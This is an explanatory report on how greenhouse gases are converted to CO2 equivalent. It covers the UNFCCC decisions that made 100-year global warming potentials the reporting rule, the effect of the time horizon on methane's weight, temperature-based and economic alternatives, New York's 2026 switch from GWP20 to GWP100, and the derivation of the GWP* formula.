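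The first reports were due by the end of 2024. By November 2026, 140 of the agreement's roughly 195 parties had submitted one and experts had completed 112 reviews, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for that month's climate conference. The draft apparently fed into the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the pact, so the numbers are the organisers' count and not part of an agreed decision. The reports cover more of the world's emissions than the number still missing suggests. The first hundred or so already represented about 75% of global emissions in 2020, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025).

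By June 2026, 91 developing countries had reported. The UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) describes their difficulties. Many depend on a few trained people and lose much of their expertise when one of them leaves. Many also hire foreign consultants to compile the inventory, with money that arrives project by project. This makes it hard to keep methods consistent from one report to the next, as a reliable trend requires. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

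### Short-lived pollutants

The 2006 Guidelines have no full methods for several pollutants that affect the climate for only days or weeks, including soot (black carbon), nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. The IPCC is writing a separate methodology report on these short-lived climate forcers. *Gi innspill på rapport om kortlevde klimadrivere* (Norwegian Environment Agency, 2026) explains that the IPCC report leaves out methane and the short-lived HFCs because the existing guidelines cover them.

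The IPCC's *2027 Methodology Report on Inventories for Short-lived Climate Forcers* would have countries report these pollutants in tonnes of each substance, without converting them to CO2e. A single conversion factor would be hard to defend for many of them. Sulphur dioxide, for example, cools the planet, and the effect of soot depends on where it is emitted.

Experts and governments finished reviewing the second draft in October 2026. The authors will next meet in Bangkok from 8 to 11 December, and governments will review the final draft between March and May 2027. Publication is planned for the second half of that year. The timetable had been at risk because governments failed to agree on the IPCC's budget in October. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they settled the 2027 budget in early December, which allows the panel's work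 to continue.

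## How the 100-year value became the rule, and what it makes comparable

A national inventory gives the tonnes of each gas, but the IPCC has published several sets of factors for converting them to carbon dioxide equivalent, over several time horizons. Governments chose which set to use in a series of treaty decisions. The 100-year values began as an option in 1995 and became binding for developed countries' targets in 1997. Until the 2020s, however, the rules for developed and developing countries gave methane different values.

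### From an option to a rule

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the later agreements build, tells countries to consider how much each gas contributes to climate change but names no method for calculating it. In December 1993 the treaty's interim secretariat asked negotiators to pick one. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Methodologies to calculate the contributions of different gases to climate change* (1993) asks whether national reports should use global warming potentials at all, and whether the best time horizon would be 20, 50, 100 or 500 years. The secretariat thought these potentials would mainly help governments compare national efforts and help each country cut whichever gases were cheapest to cut.

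Methane's 100-year value was then 11, counting only its direct effect, because the IPCC had judged its earlier estimates of the indirect effects too uncertain to use. The secretariat acknowledged that scientists considered the work preliminary, but wrote that governments would soon need agreed values that were simple to use.

The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Methodological issues* (1995) proposed that countries "may" use the 100-year values, and may also use at least one other time horizon. The first conference of the convention's parties agreed to this in decision 4/CP.1. In 1996, according to the UNFCCC, the parties decided that developed countries that used such values should use the 100-year ones.

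The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made the factors binding because it limited developed countries' total emissions in CO2e. Without agreed factors, nobody could have worked out whether a country had met its limit. Article 5.3 (UNFCCC, 1998) requires factors that the IPCC has accepted and the conference has agreed, but it does not mention 100 years. Decision 2/CP.3, which the conference adopted on the same day, specifies the 100-year values from the IPCC's Second Assessment Report. Countries could also use other horizons, but "for information purposes only".

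Article 5.3 also says that revised factors apply only to commitment periods adopted after the revision. Suppose a country emitted 40 Mt of CO2, 1 Mt of methane and 0.02 Mt of nitrous oxide in 1990, and its Kyoto target was 92% of that level. With the Second report's values, its 1990 total is 67.2 Mt CO2e, so its allowance for the five years from 2008 to 2012 is:

67.2 × 0.92 × 5 ≈ 309 Mt CO2e

The IPCC published higher methane values in 2001 and 2007, before the period began. The 2007 values would have raised both the country's allowance, to 326 Mt, and its counted methane emissions, but under Article 5.3 neither number changed. Keeping the values fixed mattered even more because countries could sell spare allowances to each other, and a revision partway through would have changed how many they had available to sell.

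### The decisions since Kyoto

| Year | Decision | What it covers | IPCC report | Methane factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2/CP.3 | Kyoto targets for 2008–2012 | Second | 21 |
| 2002 | 17/CP.8 and 18/CP.8 | Reports under the convention | Second | 21 |
| 2011 | 4/CMP.7 | Kyoto targets for the second period | Fourth | 25 |
| 2013 | 24/CP.19 | Developed countries' inventories from 2015 | Fourth | 25 |
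| 2018 | 18/CMA.1 | Reports under the Paris Agreement | Fifth, or a later one the parties agree on | 28 or 30 |
| 2021 | 5/CMA.3 | Reports under the Paris Agreement | Fifth, without the fossil methane value | 28 |
| 2022 | 7/CP.27 | All countries' reports under the convention | Fifth, without the fossil methane value | 28 |

Decision 24/CP.19, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014), applied only to developed countries. Under the 2002 decision, developing countries that wanted to report a total in CO2e were still supposed to use the 1995 values. So from 2015, the rules counted a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of CO2e in Germany and 21 in Brazil.

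The Paris Agreement ended this split for the reports it requires. Paragraph 37 of the annex to decision 18/CMA.1, the UNFCCC reporting rules from 2018, requires every party to use 100-year values from the Fifth Assessment Report, or from a later report if the parties agree on one. The Fifth report gives one value for fossil methane and another for all other methane, so the rule left unclear which to use. Decision 5/CMA.3 settled this in 2021 by naming the exact table and excluding the fossil value, so a tonne of methane from a gas well now counts the same as a tonne from a cow. Countries may separately report the CO2 that methane turns into, but they must then show their totals with and without it.

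The convention and the Paris Agreement are separate treaties with separate reporting duties, so without a further decision, a developed country would have had to count methane at 25 for one and 28 for the other. UNFCCC's *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of greenhouse gases* (2022) gives the need for "consistent and synchronized requirements" as the reason to act. The COP27 conference then extended the Paris values to all reporting under the convention. The decision, in UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence*, gave countries until 31 December 2024 to switch, the same deadline as for their first Paris reports.

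Under both treaties, a country may add a second total that uses another metric, such as global temperature-change potential (GTP), which compares the gases by their effect on temperature at a chosen future date. The country must state the values it used and which IPCC report they came from. The second total cannot replace the official one. The Paris rules also require each country to report every gas in tonnes, so outside analysts can recalculate its total with any metric.

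### The 2028 review

COP27 also decided that when governments review the Paris reporting rules, by 2028, they must consider whether to update the values. If they do update them, the Sixth report's values are the most likely choice, since governments have yet to settle the timetable for the Seventh. Those values would make little difference to most totals. The total for the country in the Kyoto example would fall from 73.3 to 72.5 Mt CO2e if none of its methane came from fossil fuels.

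The review could also go further than paragraph 37, which allows the Paris parties to adopt newer values only if they are 100-year global warming potentials. They would have to rewrite the paragraph to adopt anything else. An earlier UNFCCC draft of the COP27 decision contained a similar limit for the convention, in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed. The final decision omits this limit, so it does not commit the convention's parties to 100-year values in future.

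The formal talks on metrics made no progress in 2026, and none was planned. In 2022 the convention's scientific advisory body had postponed its next discussion until its 66th session, in 2027. The latest step that the UNFCCC lists is a June 2023 workshop where IPCC scientists presented the findings of the Sixth Assessment Report.

### Why negotiators chose 100 years and kept it

The IPCC wrote in 1992 that no single time horizon was ideal for every use. Negotiators later asked the panel for values over 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 years, and the secretariat's 1995 paper recommended 100 without giving a reason.

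Climate Analytics' *Greenhouse gas accounting metrics under the Paris Agreement* describes the 100-year horizon as a balance between short-term and long-term effects. A 500-year horizon gives short-lived gases little weight and so could lead to faster warming. A 20-year horizon favours cuts in methane, which could leave more CO2 in the air and cause more warming later. This is a reasonable argument for an intermediate horizon, but it would support 50 or 200 years about as well as 100. The 1995 paper fits better with Keith Shine's suggestion that the 100-year convention was an accident.

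The 100-year value seems to have lasted because the scientific advisory body kept putting off the question of which metric to use. In 2011 the body acknowledged that the conversion factors had not been designed for any particular policy goal, and that the 100-year version had limitations for short-lived gases. That year, the Kyoto parties asked it to assess which metric would suit a third commitment period. By 2016 they had not begun to negotiate such a period, so the body put the assessment aside until they did. In its separate talks under the convention, it postponed the subject in 2016, 2017 and 2022.

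Scientists and governments also gave each other reasons to keep using the 100-year values. In UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023), Jim Skea, then co-chair of the IPCC group that assesses ways to cut emissions, said that interaction between science and policy had led both to converge on these values. The group had used them in its 2022 report for procedural as well as scientific reasons, and governments chose them again at COP27 later that year.

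Climate Analytics argues that a different metric could make the Paris Agreement's goals inconsistent, because governments negotiated them with GWP100 in mind. Countries have also used GWP100 to set their own targets. Changing the metric would make some targets easier to meet and others harder, and governments whose targets became harder would have a reason to object.

### When the factors change and emissions do not

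Even a small update can decide whether a country meets its target. Suppose the same country, which emitted 40 Mt of CO2, 1 Mt of methane and 0.02 Mt of nitrous oxide in its base year, promises to cut its total by 25%. By the target year it has reduced its CO2 to 22 Mt and left the other gases unchanged.

| IPCC values | Base year (Mt CO2e) | Target year (Mt CO2e) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth report | 71.0 | 53.0 | 25.4% |
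| Fifth report | 73.3 | 55.3 | 24.6% |

The country meets its target with the Fourth report's values and misses it with the Fifth's. The Fifth report's values give methane more weight, which raises the base-year total, so the country's 18 Mt cut in CO2 is a smaller share of it. If a neighbour with the same starting emissions cut 0.7 Mt of methane and no CO2, the change in values would raise its percentage cut from 24.7% to 26.7%, and it would meet the target instead of missing it.

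The effect is larger if the target is a fixed number of tonnes. A 25% cut calculated with the Fourth report's values gives a limit of 53.2 Mt. If the government keeps that limit and counts its emissions with the Fifth report's values, it exceeds the limit by 2.1 Mt. To keep the target equally demanding, it must also recalculate the limit.

Kyoto avoided this problem by fixing the factors for each period. The Paris rules instead require a country to update its base-year figures when it recalculates its inventory, but only "as appropriate", and the country assesses for itself whether it has met its target. To check that assessment, a reader needs to know which factors the country used for the target and which for its latest emissions.

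### What the unit makes comparable

Carbon dioxide equivalence makes emissions comparable. It makes pledges comparable only if someone can turn them into emissions.

Under Kyoto this was fairly easy, because every target was a percentage of a country's emissions in a base year. The targets ranged from 92% for the European Community to 110% for Iceland, with 93% for the United States and 94% for Japan. The base year was usually 1990, but Poland used 1988, and any country could use 1995 for the fluorinated gases. Anyone with the inventories and the list of percentages could work out the total emissions the treaty allowed.

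The Paris Agreement lets each country choose the form of its pledge. Its reporting rules mention absolute cuts, cuts in emissions intensity (emissions per unit of economic output), cuts below a projected level, and policies with no emissions target. Countries also choose how to track their progress, and hectares of new forest are an acceptable measure. Four pledges show how much the forms differ:

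| Pledge | Type | What an analyst needs to add it to others |
|---|---|---|
| EU: cut net emissions by at least 55% from 1990 to 2030 | Absolute | The 1990 total, including forests |
| India (2022): cut emissions per unit of GDP by 45% from 2005 to 2030 | Intensity | The size of India's economy in 2030 |
| Indonesia (2022): emit 31.89% less in 2030 than projected, or 43.2% less with foreign support | Against a projection | The projection, and a guess about the support |
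| Egypt (2015): improve energy efficiency, expand renewables and reform energy subsidies | No emissions figure | An estimate of what each policy will achieve |

The EU's pledge needs the fewest assumptions, though a recalculated inventory can still change its 1990 figure.

How much India's pledge allows it to emit depends heavily on economic growth. If the economy grows by 6% a year between 2005 and 2030, it ends up 4.3 times as large, and the pledge allows emissions of 4.3 × 0.55 ≈ 2.4 times the 2005 level. At 7% a year, the pledge allows 3.0 times the 2005 level. One extra percentage point of annual growth therefore raises the permitted emissions by about a quarter, which is many times the effect of any recent change in the conversion factors.

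Indonesia projected emissions of 2,869 Mt CO2e in 2030 without new policies. Its pledge allows 1,954 Mt, or 1,630 Mt with foreign support. Both are above the 1,334 Mt that the pledge gives for 2010, so even a 43.2% cut from the projection leaves room for growth. Indonesia also made the projection itself, and if it had been 10% higher, the same percentage cut without support would have allowed another 195 Mt.

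Egypt's first pledge cannot be added to a total until someone models its policies. An analyst could assume that the policies change nothing or that they all work as planned, and the pledge contains little information for choosing between the two.

If a country's target is weaker than what its current policies are likely to achieve, Climate Action Tracker replaces the pledge with its own projection of those policies. This is sensible, because a country is unlikely to raise its emissions just to reach a lax target. But the resulting total is partly a forecast, not just a sum of government pledges.

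### What the UN totals cover

The choice of metric causes few of these difficulties. Denison, Forster and Smith (2019), in *Guidance on emissions metrics for nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement*, note that many pledges give emissions in CO2e and most often use global warming potential as the metric. The Paris rules gave countries some freedom in accounting for their first pledges, but from the second pledge on, countries must follow the common accounting guidance, which points to the same metrics as the reporting rules.

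Coverage varies more, though it is improving. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covers 64 new pledges from countries that produced about 30% of global emissions in 2019. Of these countries, 89% set targets for their whole economy, up from 81% in their previous pledges. The others left out some sectors, so analysts have to estimate future emissions from those sectors.

According to UNFCCC's *Additional information on domestic mitigation measures* (2025), 27 of the 64 countries gave both a target they would meet on their own and one that depended on conditions, usually outside money or technology. The synthesis puts the group's 2035 emissions at 13.0 billion tonnes of CO2e, with a range of 12.0 to 13.9 billion, and at 12.3 billion if countries also meet all the conditional parts. The range represents a cut of 11% to 24% from 2019 levels. Although all these figures are in the same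 unit, the upper estimate of the cut is more than twice the lower one.

The total also depends on which countries it includes. A UN update in November 2025 covered 86 pledges and projected that global emissions would be about 12% below the 2019 level by 2035 (IISD, 2025). The October 2026 synthesis covered more countries but projected a cut of only 6%. Hürriyet Daily News links the smaller cut to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

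## The choice of time horizon and the weight of methane

A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2 over 100 years. Over 20 years it counts as 84 tonnes in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report and about 81 in the Sixth. The country in the earlier example, which emits 40 Mt of CO2, 1 Mt of methane and 0.02 Mt of nitrous oxide a year, has a total of 73.3 Mt CO2e with the 100-year values (GWP100) and 129.3 Mt with the 20-year values (GWP20). Methane's share of the total rises from 38% to 65%.

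### Why the factor falls as the horizon lengthens

A gas's global warming potential is its summed forcing divided by that of CO2. The IPCC's Sixth report lists both sums, in trillionths of a watt-year per square metre for each kilogram emitted:

| Horizon | Methane | CO2 | Methane's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.98 | 0.0243 | 81.2 |
| 100 years | 2.49 | 0.0895 | 27.9 |
| 500 years | 2.50 | 0.314 | 7.95 |

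In its first 20 years, a kilogram of methane causes 80% of the forcing it causes over a century, while a kilogram of CO2 causes 27%. Extending the horizon from 20 to 100 years therefore raises methane's cumulative forcing by a quarter but makes CO2's 3.7 times as large, which lowers methane's CO2-equivalence factor from 81 to 28. Over 500 years the factor falls to 8, almost entirely because CO2's cumulative forcing keeps growing.

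### Two projects and one budget

Suppose a government has €10 million and can pay for one of two projects. The first would capture 10,000 tonnes of methane that landfills would otherwise release. The second would replace coal boilers and avoid 500,000 tonnes of CO2. Both are one-off cuts.

| | Landfill project | Boiler project |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of CO2e, GWP20 | 840,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per tonne, GWP20 | €12 | €20 |
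| Tonnes of CO2e, GWP100 | 280,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per tonne, GWP100 | €36 | €20 |

The landfill project is clearly better over 20 years but clearly worse over 100. The two are equal at a methane factor of 50, which the Fifth report's formulas give for a horizon of about 48 years.

People who agree about the science can still disagree about which project to fund. By the same formulas, the landfill project prevents more forcing in each of the first 17 years or so, and the boiler project prevents more in every year after that. A government that wants to slow warming in the 2030s should fund the landfill project, while one that cares mainly about the temperature in 2126 should replace the boilers.

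### Temperature at a date

Global temperature-change potential (GTP) compares gases by the warming that remains at a chosen date. It is the temperature change that a kilogram of gas causes *H* years after its release, divided by the change from a kilogram of CO2:

GTP(*H*) = Δ*T* of the gas(*H*) ÷ Δ*T* of CO2(*H*)

Calculating Δ*T* takes one more step than summing the forcing:

Δ*T*(*H*) = ∫₀ᴴ RF(*t*) × *R*ₜ(*H* − *t*) d*t*

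RF(*t*) is the forcing in year *t*, and *R*ₜ is the warming left from one unit of that forcing after the remaining *H* − *t* years. Early forcing counts for less than late forcing because the planet has had more time to lose some of the heat.

GWP is a sum over a period and GTP is a value at a date, like the energy a heater uses over a day and the temperature of the house at midnight. A heater that runs at full power in the morning and then switches off may use more energy than one that runs on low all day, yet the house can be warmer at midnight with the second. The IPCC remarks that the name "global warming potential" is somewhat misleading and that "relative cumulative forcing index" would fit better.

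The two measures give these values in the Fifth report:

| Gas | GWP20 | GWP100 | GTP20 | GTP100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 84 | 28 | 67 | 4 |
| HFC-134a | 3,710 | 1,300 | 3,050 | 201 |
| Nitrous oxide | 264 | 265 | 277 | 234 |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | 4,880 | 6,630 | 5,270 | 8,040 |

The choice of time horizon barely matters for nitrous oxide. For carbon tetrafluoride, which lasts 50,000 years, a longer horizon raises the factor. Methane's weight changes most, from 84 to 4, and countries also emit it in large amounts. With GTP100, the example country's total would be 48.7 Mt CO2e, with 8% of it from methane.

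Methane's GTP100 is above zero, even though the gas has gone after 100 years, because the ocean has stored some of the heat and releases it slowly. In the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, the warming from a pulse of methane falls by 55% between year 50 and year 100, while the warming from a pulse of CO2 falls by only 8%, so methane's GTP drops from 11 to about 5.

GTP is closer than GWP to what the Paris Agreement aims to limit, but it is more uncertain because it depends on how strongly the climate responds to forcing and how fast the ocean takes up heat. The IPCC puts the uncertainty of methane's GTP100 at ±75%, against ±40% for its GWP100. Counting the extra CO2 that warming leaves in the air raises methane's GWP100 from 28 to 34 and its GTP100 from 4 to 11. Under a treaty that used GTP100, this one modelling choice would have nearly tripled methane's factor.

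### Why science cannot pick the horizon

Methane's warming comes earlier than CO2's, so no quantity of CO2 can reproduce its pattern over time. GWP100 treats one tonne of methane as equal to 28 tonnes of CO2 because the two cause the same total forcing over a century. By the Fifth report's formulas, the CO2 at first causes less than a quarter of the methane's forcing. Their forcing is equal after about 25 years, and after 50 the CO2 causes more than six times as much.

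Anyone who calls a methane emission equivalent to a carbon dioxide emission has to say which effect they are comparing and over what time. The effect could be forcing, temperature, sea level or economic damage. It could be measured in a single year, such as 2050 or 2150, or added up over all the years until then. The IPCC points out that equivalence in one effect doesn't guarantee equivalence in another.

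The choice of time horizon also puts some people's interests ahead of others'. GWP20 gives full weight to forcing 19 years from now and none to forcing 21 years from now. GWP100 weights forcing equally for 100 years and ignores it after that. A farmer facing drought in the 2030s does better under GWP20, while someone born in 2090 probably does better under GWP100.

Scientists can use physics to predict what each choice would do to the climate, but not to decide how much a hot decade now matters compared with one a century from now. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC found "no scientific argument for selecting 100 years compared with other choices" and called the horizon a value judgement. According to Fuglestvedt and colleagues, an IPCC expert meeting in 2009 had already told the UN climate convention much the same.

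The weakest point in the argument is probably the step from "someone must choose" to "science has nothing to choose by". Governments have already agreed on temperature goals, and a goal narrows the options. Abernethy (2021), in *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons*, took the emission scenarios that meet each Paris goal and worked out the horizon that fits them:

| Goal | Horizon (90% range) | Methane GWP | Methane GTP |
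|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 24 years (7–41) | 75 | 41 |
| 2°C | 58 years (41–74) | 42 | 9 |

Both GWP values are well above 28, so by this method GWP100 gives methane too little weight for either goal. But the method only moves the value judgement to two other choices. Choosing 2°C instead of 1.5°C nearly halves methane's GWP, and the choice between GWP and GTP matters even more. The ranges are also wide. The 24 years run to a fixed end date of 2045, so if governments kept that date, the horizon would now be 19 years and methane's factor would rise every year.

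### The case for keeping a convention

A choice of time horizon may be sensible even if science can't settle it. Countries also choose a voting age, and 18 is useful although biology doesn't single it out. A convention needs to serve its purpose and stay the same long enough for people to plan around it.

In *Metrics for methane emissions*, written for the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, Moosmann and Herold (2023) conclude that GWP100 is a good choice for deciding which measures to take first. They ask whether a metric rests on objective physical properties, whether it suits the Paris goals and emissions trading, whether the IPCC regularly publishes its values, and whether those values change little over about 50 years of planning. GWP20 leaves out any effect after 20 years, and GTP is more uncertain and works only if its date matches that of the temperature target.

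Some of these criteria favour whichever metric is already in use. The IPCC publishes GWP20 as regularly as GWP100, and methane's GWP20 changed by only about 3% between the last two reports. The objection that GWP20 leaves out warming more than 20 years after emission is better, because the Paris goals have no end date. A similar objection applies to GWP100, though much less strongly.

Governments could also avoid the conversion by setting separate targets for long-lived and short-lived gases. More than 150 countries have taken a similar approach in the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. But the government in the example still has only €10 million, and separate targets don't determine which project it should fund.

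### What economists would use instead

Economists have criticised physical metrics since the early 1990s, because a government that trades one gas against another is really comparing costs and harms. One of their alternatives is the ratio of marginal damages: the harm from one more tonne of methane divided by the harm from one more tonne of CO2. An analyst works out how much warmer the extra tonne makes each future year, puts a price on the harm, and adds up the years:

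∫ *D*(*t*) × Δ*T*(*t*) × *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

*D*(*t*) is the harm from one more unit of warming in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight. The sum needs no end date because distant years add little to it. The discount rate replaces the time horizon, and the IPCC describes the choice of rate as a value judgement too.

One can also work backwards from a methane factor to the discount rate that would produce it. A rough estimate discounts forcing instead of harm, using the Fifth report's decay curves and no end date. On this estimate, a factor of 28 corresponds to a rate of about 1% a year, and a factor of 84 to about 8%. Forcing a century from now counts for 37% as much as forcing today at the 1% rate, and 0.03% as much at the 8% rate.

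These rates are too low for harm measured in money, because the same forcing will probably do more damage later. Each further tenth of a degree does more harm in a hotter world, and a larger economy has more to lose. If the damage from a unit of forcing grows by 2% a year, GWP100 matches a discount rate of about 3% and GWP20 one of about 10%. *Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics* (Tanaka, Boucher and colleagues, 2020) uses discount rates from 2 to 6% in its cost model, a range that includes the GWP100 rate but is far below the GWP20 rate. This supports the 100-year horizon, for which the UN secretariat gave no reason in 1995, but it depends on the 2% growth in damage, which is only an illustration.

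Estimates of climate damage vary widely, so other economists leave damage out. They take the temperature limit as given and look for the cheapest way to stay under it. On the cheapest path, each gas has a price in each year, which is what an emitter would pay to release one more tonne. In 2001, Manne and Richels proposed using methane's price divided by that of CO2 as the conversion factor.

This factor changes over time. If the world reaches its limit in 2063, only about 5% of a tonne of methane released in 2026 will be in the air by then, so it uses up little of the limit, while a tonne released in 2060 uses up a lot. Tanaka and colleagues calculated the factor with a simple model of the climate and the cost of cutting emissions. On a path that levels off at 2°C in 2063, methane's factor passes 28 after 2040 and then settles near its 50-year GWP of about 48. On paths that overshoot the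 goal and come back down, the factor rises later and more steeply. Because cutting methane is the quickest way to cool the planet, the factor peaks above the 20-year GWP just before the temperature returns to the goal, then drops abruptly.

Tanaka and colleagues then measured how much a fixed factor adds to costs. They made the model spend up to 28 times as much on avoiding the last tonne of methane as on the last tonne of CO2, in every year, and compared the total cost up to 2200 with the cheapest path. GWP100 added 1.4% on the 2°C path without overshoot (0.6 to 2.5% under other assumptions) and 4.0% on a path with a large overshoot of 1.5°C. On the overshoot path, GWP20 added 10.9% because it leads to expensive methane cuts long before they are needed. GTP100 added more than 10% on every path at the standard discount rate of 4%, because it gives methane too little weight and so requires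 costly CO2 cuts to compensate.

By this standard GWP100 is the wrong metric, but using it adds little cost, at least for the next few decades. The IPCC reached a similar view from earlier studies. They found that the extra cost was small compared with the savings from covering several gases at once, although it could be substantial for a single country or project.

The result is weaker evidence against GWP20 than it seems. On the overshoot paths, the temperature has to be at or below the goal only after 2100 or 2150. The model counts the cost of cutting emissions but not the harm from the heat in the meantime. People who favour GWP20 usually do so because they worry about that heat, and a model that leaves out the harm can't show that they are wrong. The model also assumes a single world market for emissions, which doesn't exist.

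Tanaka and colleagues suggest keeping GWP100 for now, reviewing it at each global stocktake, and moving to a shorter horizon later if the temperature path calls for it. This would save money in their model. In practice, raising methane's factor from 28 to 48 would disrupt national targets far more than the change from 25 to 28 did, and governments would be arguing about the factor just as it started to matter most.

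### New York's 20-year accounting

New York State adopted the 20-year horizon in its 2019 Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act, which defined CO2 equivalent by a gas's warming impact over "an integrated twenty-year time frame after emission" (New York State Senate, *Section 75-0101 Definitions*, 2020). The state counted each tonne of methane as 84 tonnes of CO2. It also counted emissions from producing and transporting imported fossil fuels, including methane leaks from Pennsylvania gas wells.

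The state gave this up on 26 May 2026, when it amended the law as part of its budget. The definition now uses a "one hundred-year time frame", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 75-0101*. Methane's factor falls to 27.9 if the state uses the latest IPCC values. The amendments also drop the emissions from producing imported fuels, though not those from imported electricity.

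Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) compares the old accounting with the UN's, which is close to the new rules but not identical:

| | Old state accounting | UN accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2023 (Mt CO2e) | 354.06 | 191.17 |
| Cut from 1990 to 2023 | 14.8% | 24% |

Switching from GWP20 to GWP100 and leaving out production emissions lowers New York's total by 46% without any change in what the state emits. This makes New York look much closer to its goal of a 40% cut by 2030. For natural gas, Columbia Law School attributes more of the difference to the missing production emissions than to the change in time horizon.

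The amended law is in force, but the state's regulations do not yet reflect it. In *New York Budget Amends the State’s Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects every reference to GWP20 in the regulations to change to GWP100. The state must also recalculate the emission limits, in tonnes, that it set in 2020 with the old method. Most of these changes require public procedures, which the budget deal did not. Binder and Nolette (2026), in *The Impact of New York's 2026 Climate Law Retreat*, expect lawsuits to keep shaping the outcome.

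In August 2026, the rule requiring companies to report their emissions still followed the old law. *CLCPA Overhaul Met With Enforcement Letters, Not Regulatory Action* (2026), by Barclay Damon, a law firm critical of the rule, reports that the state planned to amend the rule but had given no date. The state had moved the deadline for the first company reports from June to December 2027.

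## What GWP* calculates

Under GWP100, a herd that emits 1 Mt of methane a year and a power station that emits 28 Mt of CO2 a year each add 28 Mt CO2e to a country's yearly total. If both keep emitting at the same rate, the herd's warming roughly levels off after a few decades, while the power station's keeps growing. GWP* accounts for this difference by converting the level of methane emissions and its change over 20 years into an amount of CO2 with a similar effect on temperature. The result is given in a separate unit, CO2 warming-equivalent (CO2-we), because it isn't interchangeable with CO2e.

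In *Demonstrating GWP\** (2020), Lynch, Cain and colleagues compared methane and CO2 in a simple climate model. They first simulated 200 years of methane emissions at 4 Mt a year, about the UK's average between 1990 and 2016. Most of the warming came in the first few decades, and after that the temperature rose slowly. With the amount of CO2 that GWP100 treats as equal, the temperature rose throughout. In a second run, they held emissions steady for 50 years and then cut them to zero over the next 50. Much of the warming from methane reversed, but the warming from CO2 did not.

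### The formula

The version in current use comes from Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*:

CO2-we = 4.53 × (this year's methane) − 4.25 × (methane 20 years earlier)

Both methane figures are in CO2e, calculated with GWP100. The same formula is easier to interpret in another form:

CO2-we = 4.25 × (change in methane over 20 years) + 0.28 × (this year's methane)

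The first part covers the quick warming or cooling that follows a change in emissions. The second covers the slow warming that continues even when emissions don't change. With a methane factor of 28, the formula gives these results:

| Methane 20 years ago (Mt) | Methane this year (Mt) | Mt CO2e this year | Mt CO2-we this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 126.8 − 119 = 7.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 28 | 126.8 − 0 = 126.8 |
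| 1 | 0.938 | 26.3 | 119 − 119 = 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 114.2 − 119 = −4.8 |

The steady herd counts for 7.8 Mt, a little over a quarter of its CO2e figure. A new herd of the same size counts for about 127 Mt a year for its first 20 years. After that, GWP* subtracts the herd's earlier emissions, and its figure also drops to 7.8 Mt.

In the third case, the herd's methane emissions have fallen by about 6% in 20 years, or roughly 0.3% a year. The herd still keeps the planet warmer than it would otherwise be, but adds no further warming, so its CO2-we is zero. In the fourth, emissions have fallen faster and the planet cools slightly. IPCC's *Cross Chapter Box 2* explains that only removing CO2 from the air would have the same effect, so the result is negative.

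GWP* counts CO2 and nitrous oxide the same way CO2e does. The example country from the earlier sections, which emits 1 Mt of methane a year, has a total of 73.3 Mt CO2e. Under GWP*, its total is 53.1 Mt CO2-we if its methane emissions have been steady for 20 years, and 76.9 Mt CO2-we if they have grown from 0.8 Mt a year over that time. Both GWP* figures depend on past methane emissions as well as this year's.

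### Where the coefficients come from

The derivation starts from the definition of GWP100, which implies that a methane source and a CO2 source with the same yearly CO2e cause the same forcing in year 100 if both run for 100 years. So a century of methane at 1 tonne of CO2e a year corresponds to 100 tonnes of CO2. But methane's forcing gets close to its final level within a few decades, so most of the CO2 has to be emitted early to match it.

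Myles Allen, a climate physicist at Oxford, and other researchers published the first version called GWP* in 2018. They assigned all 100 tonnes to the first 20 years, at 5 tonnes a year, and none to later years, so steady methane emissions counted as zero.

That was slightly too low, because the deep ocean takes centuries to finish warming after forcing rises. *Methane and the Paris Agreement temperature goals* (Cain, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) estimates that if methane's forcing stayed at its 2020 level, it would still add nearly 0.1°C by 2100. The 2019 version allows for this. In *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019) put 75 of the 100 tonnes into the first 20 years and spread the other 25 evenly over the century. That comes to 3.75 + 0.25 = 4 tonnes a year for the first 20 years and 0.25 tonnes a year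 after that. They chose the split by fitting the formula to modelled methane warming between 1900 and 2100 in three standard emission scenarios.

Smith, Cain and Allen then arrived at the same split without using temperature at all. They describe the link between CO2 emissions and forcing with one equation:

*α* × (CO2 emissions) = d*F*/d*t* + *ρF*

*F* is the forcing, *α* is a constant, and *ρ* is the rate at which CO2's forcing fades once emissions stop, about 0.33% a year. Raising the forcing to a new level takes large emissions for a time, after which only enough is needed to replace what fades. Substituting methane's forcing for *F* gives the CO2 emissions that would have produced the same forcing. For a new, steady methane source, these emissions are large for roughly the first two methane lifetimes and small afterwards, which is why a 20-year gap works for methane. The amounts also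 fit, since 0.33% of 75 tonnes is 0.25 tonnes.

When 100 tonnes of CO2 are released mostly at the start of the century, more of the gas has left the atmosphere by year 100 than if it had been released evenly, so it causes too little forcing. A final correction multiplies both coefficients by about 1.13 to make up the shortfall, which raises 3.75 to 4.25 and 0.25 to 0.28.

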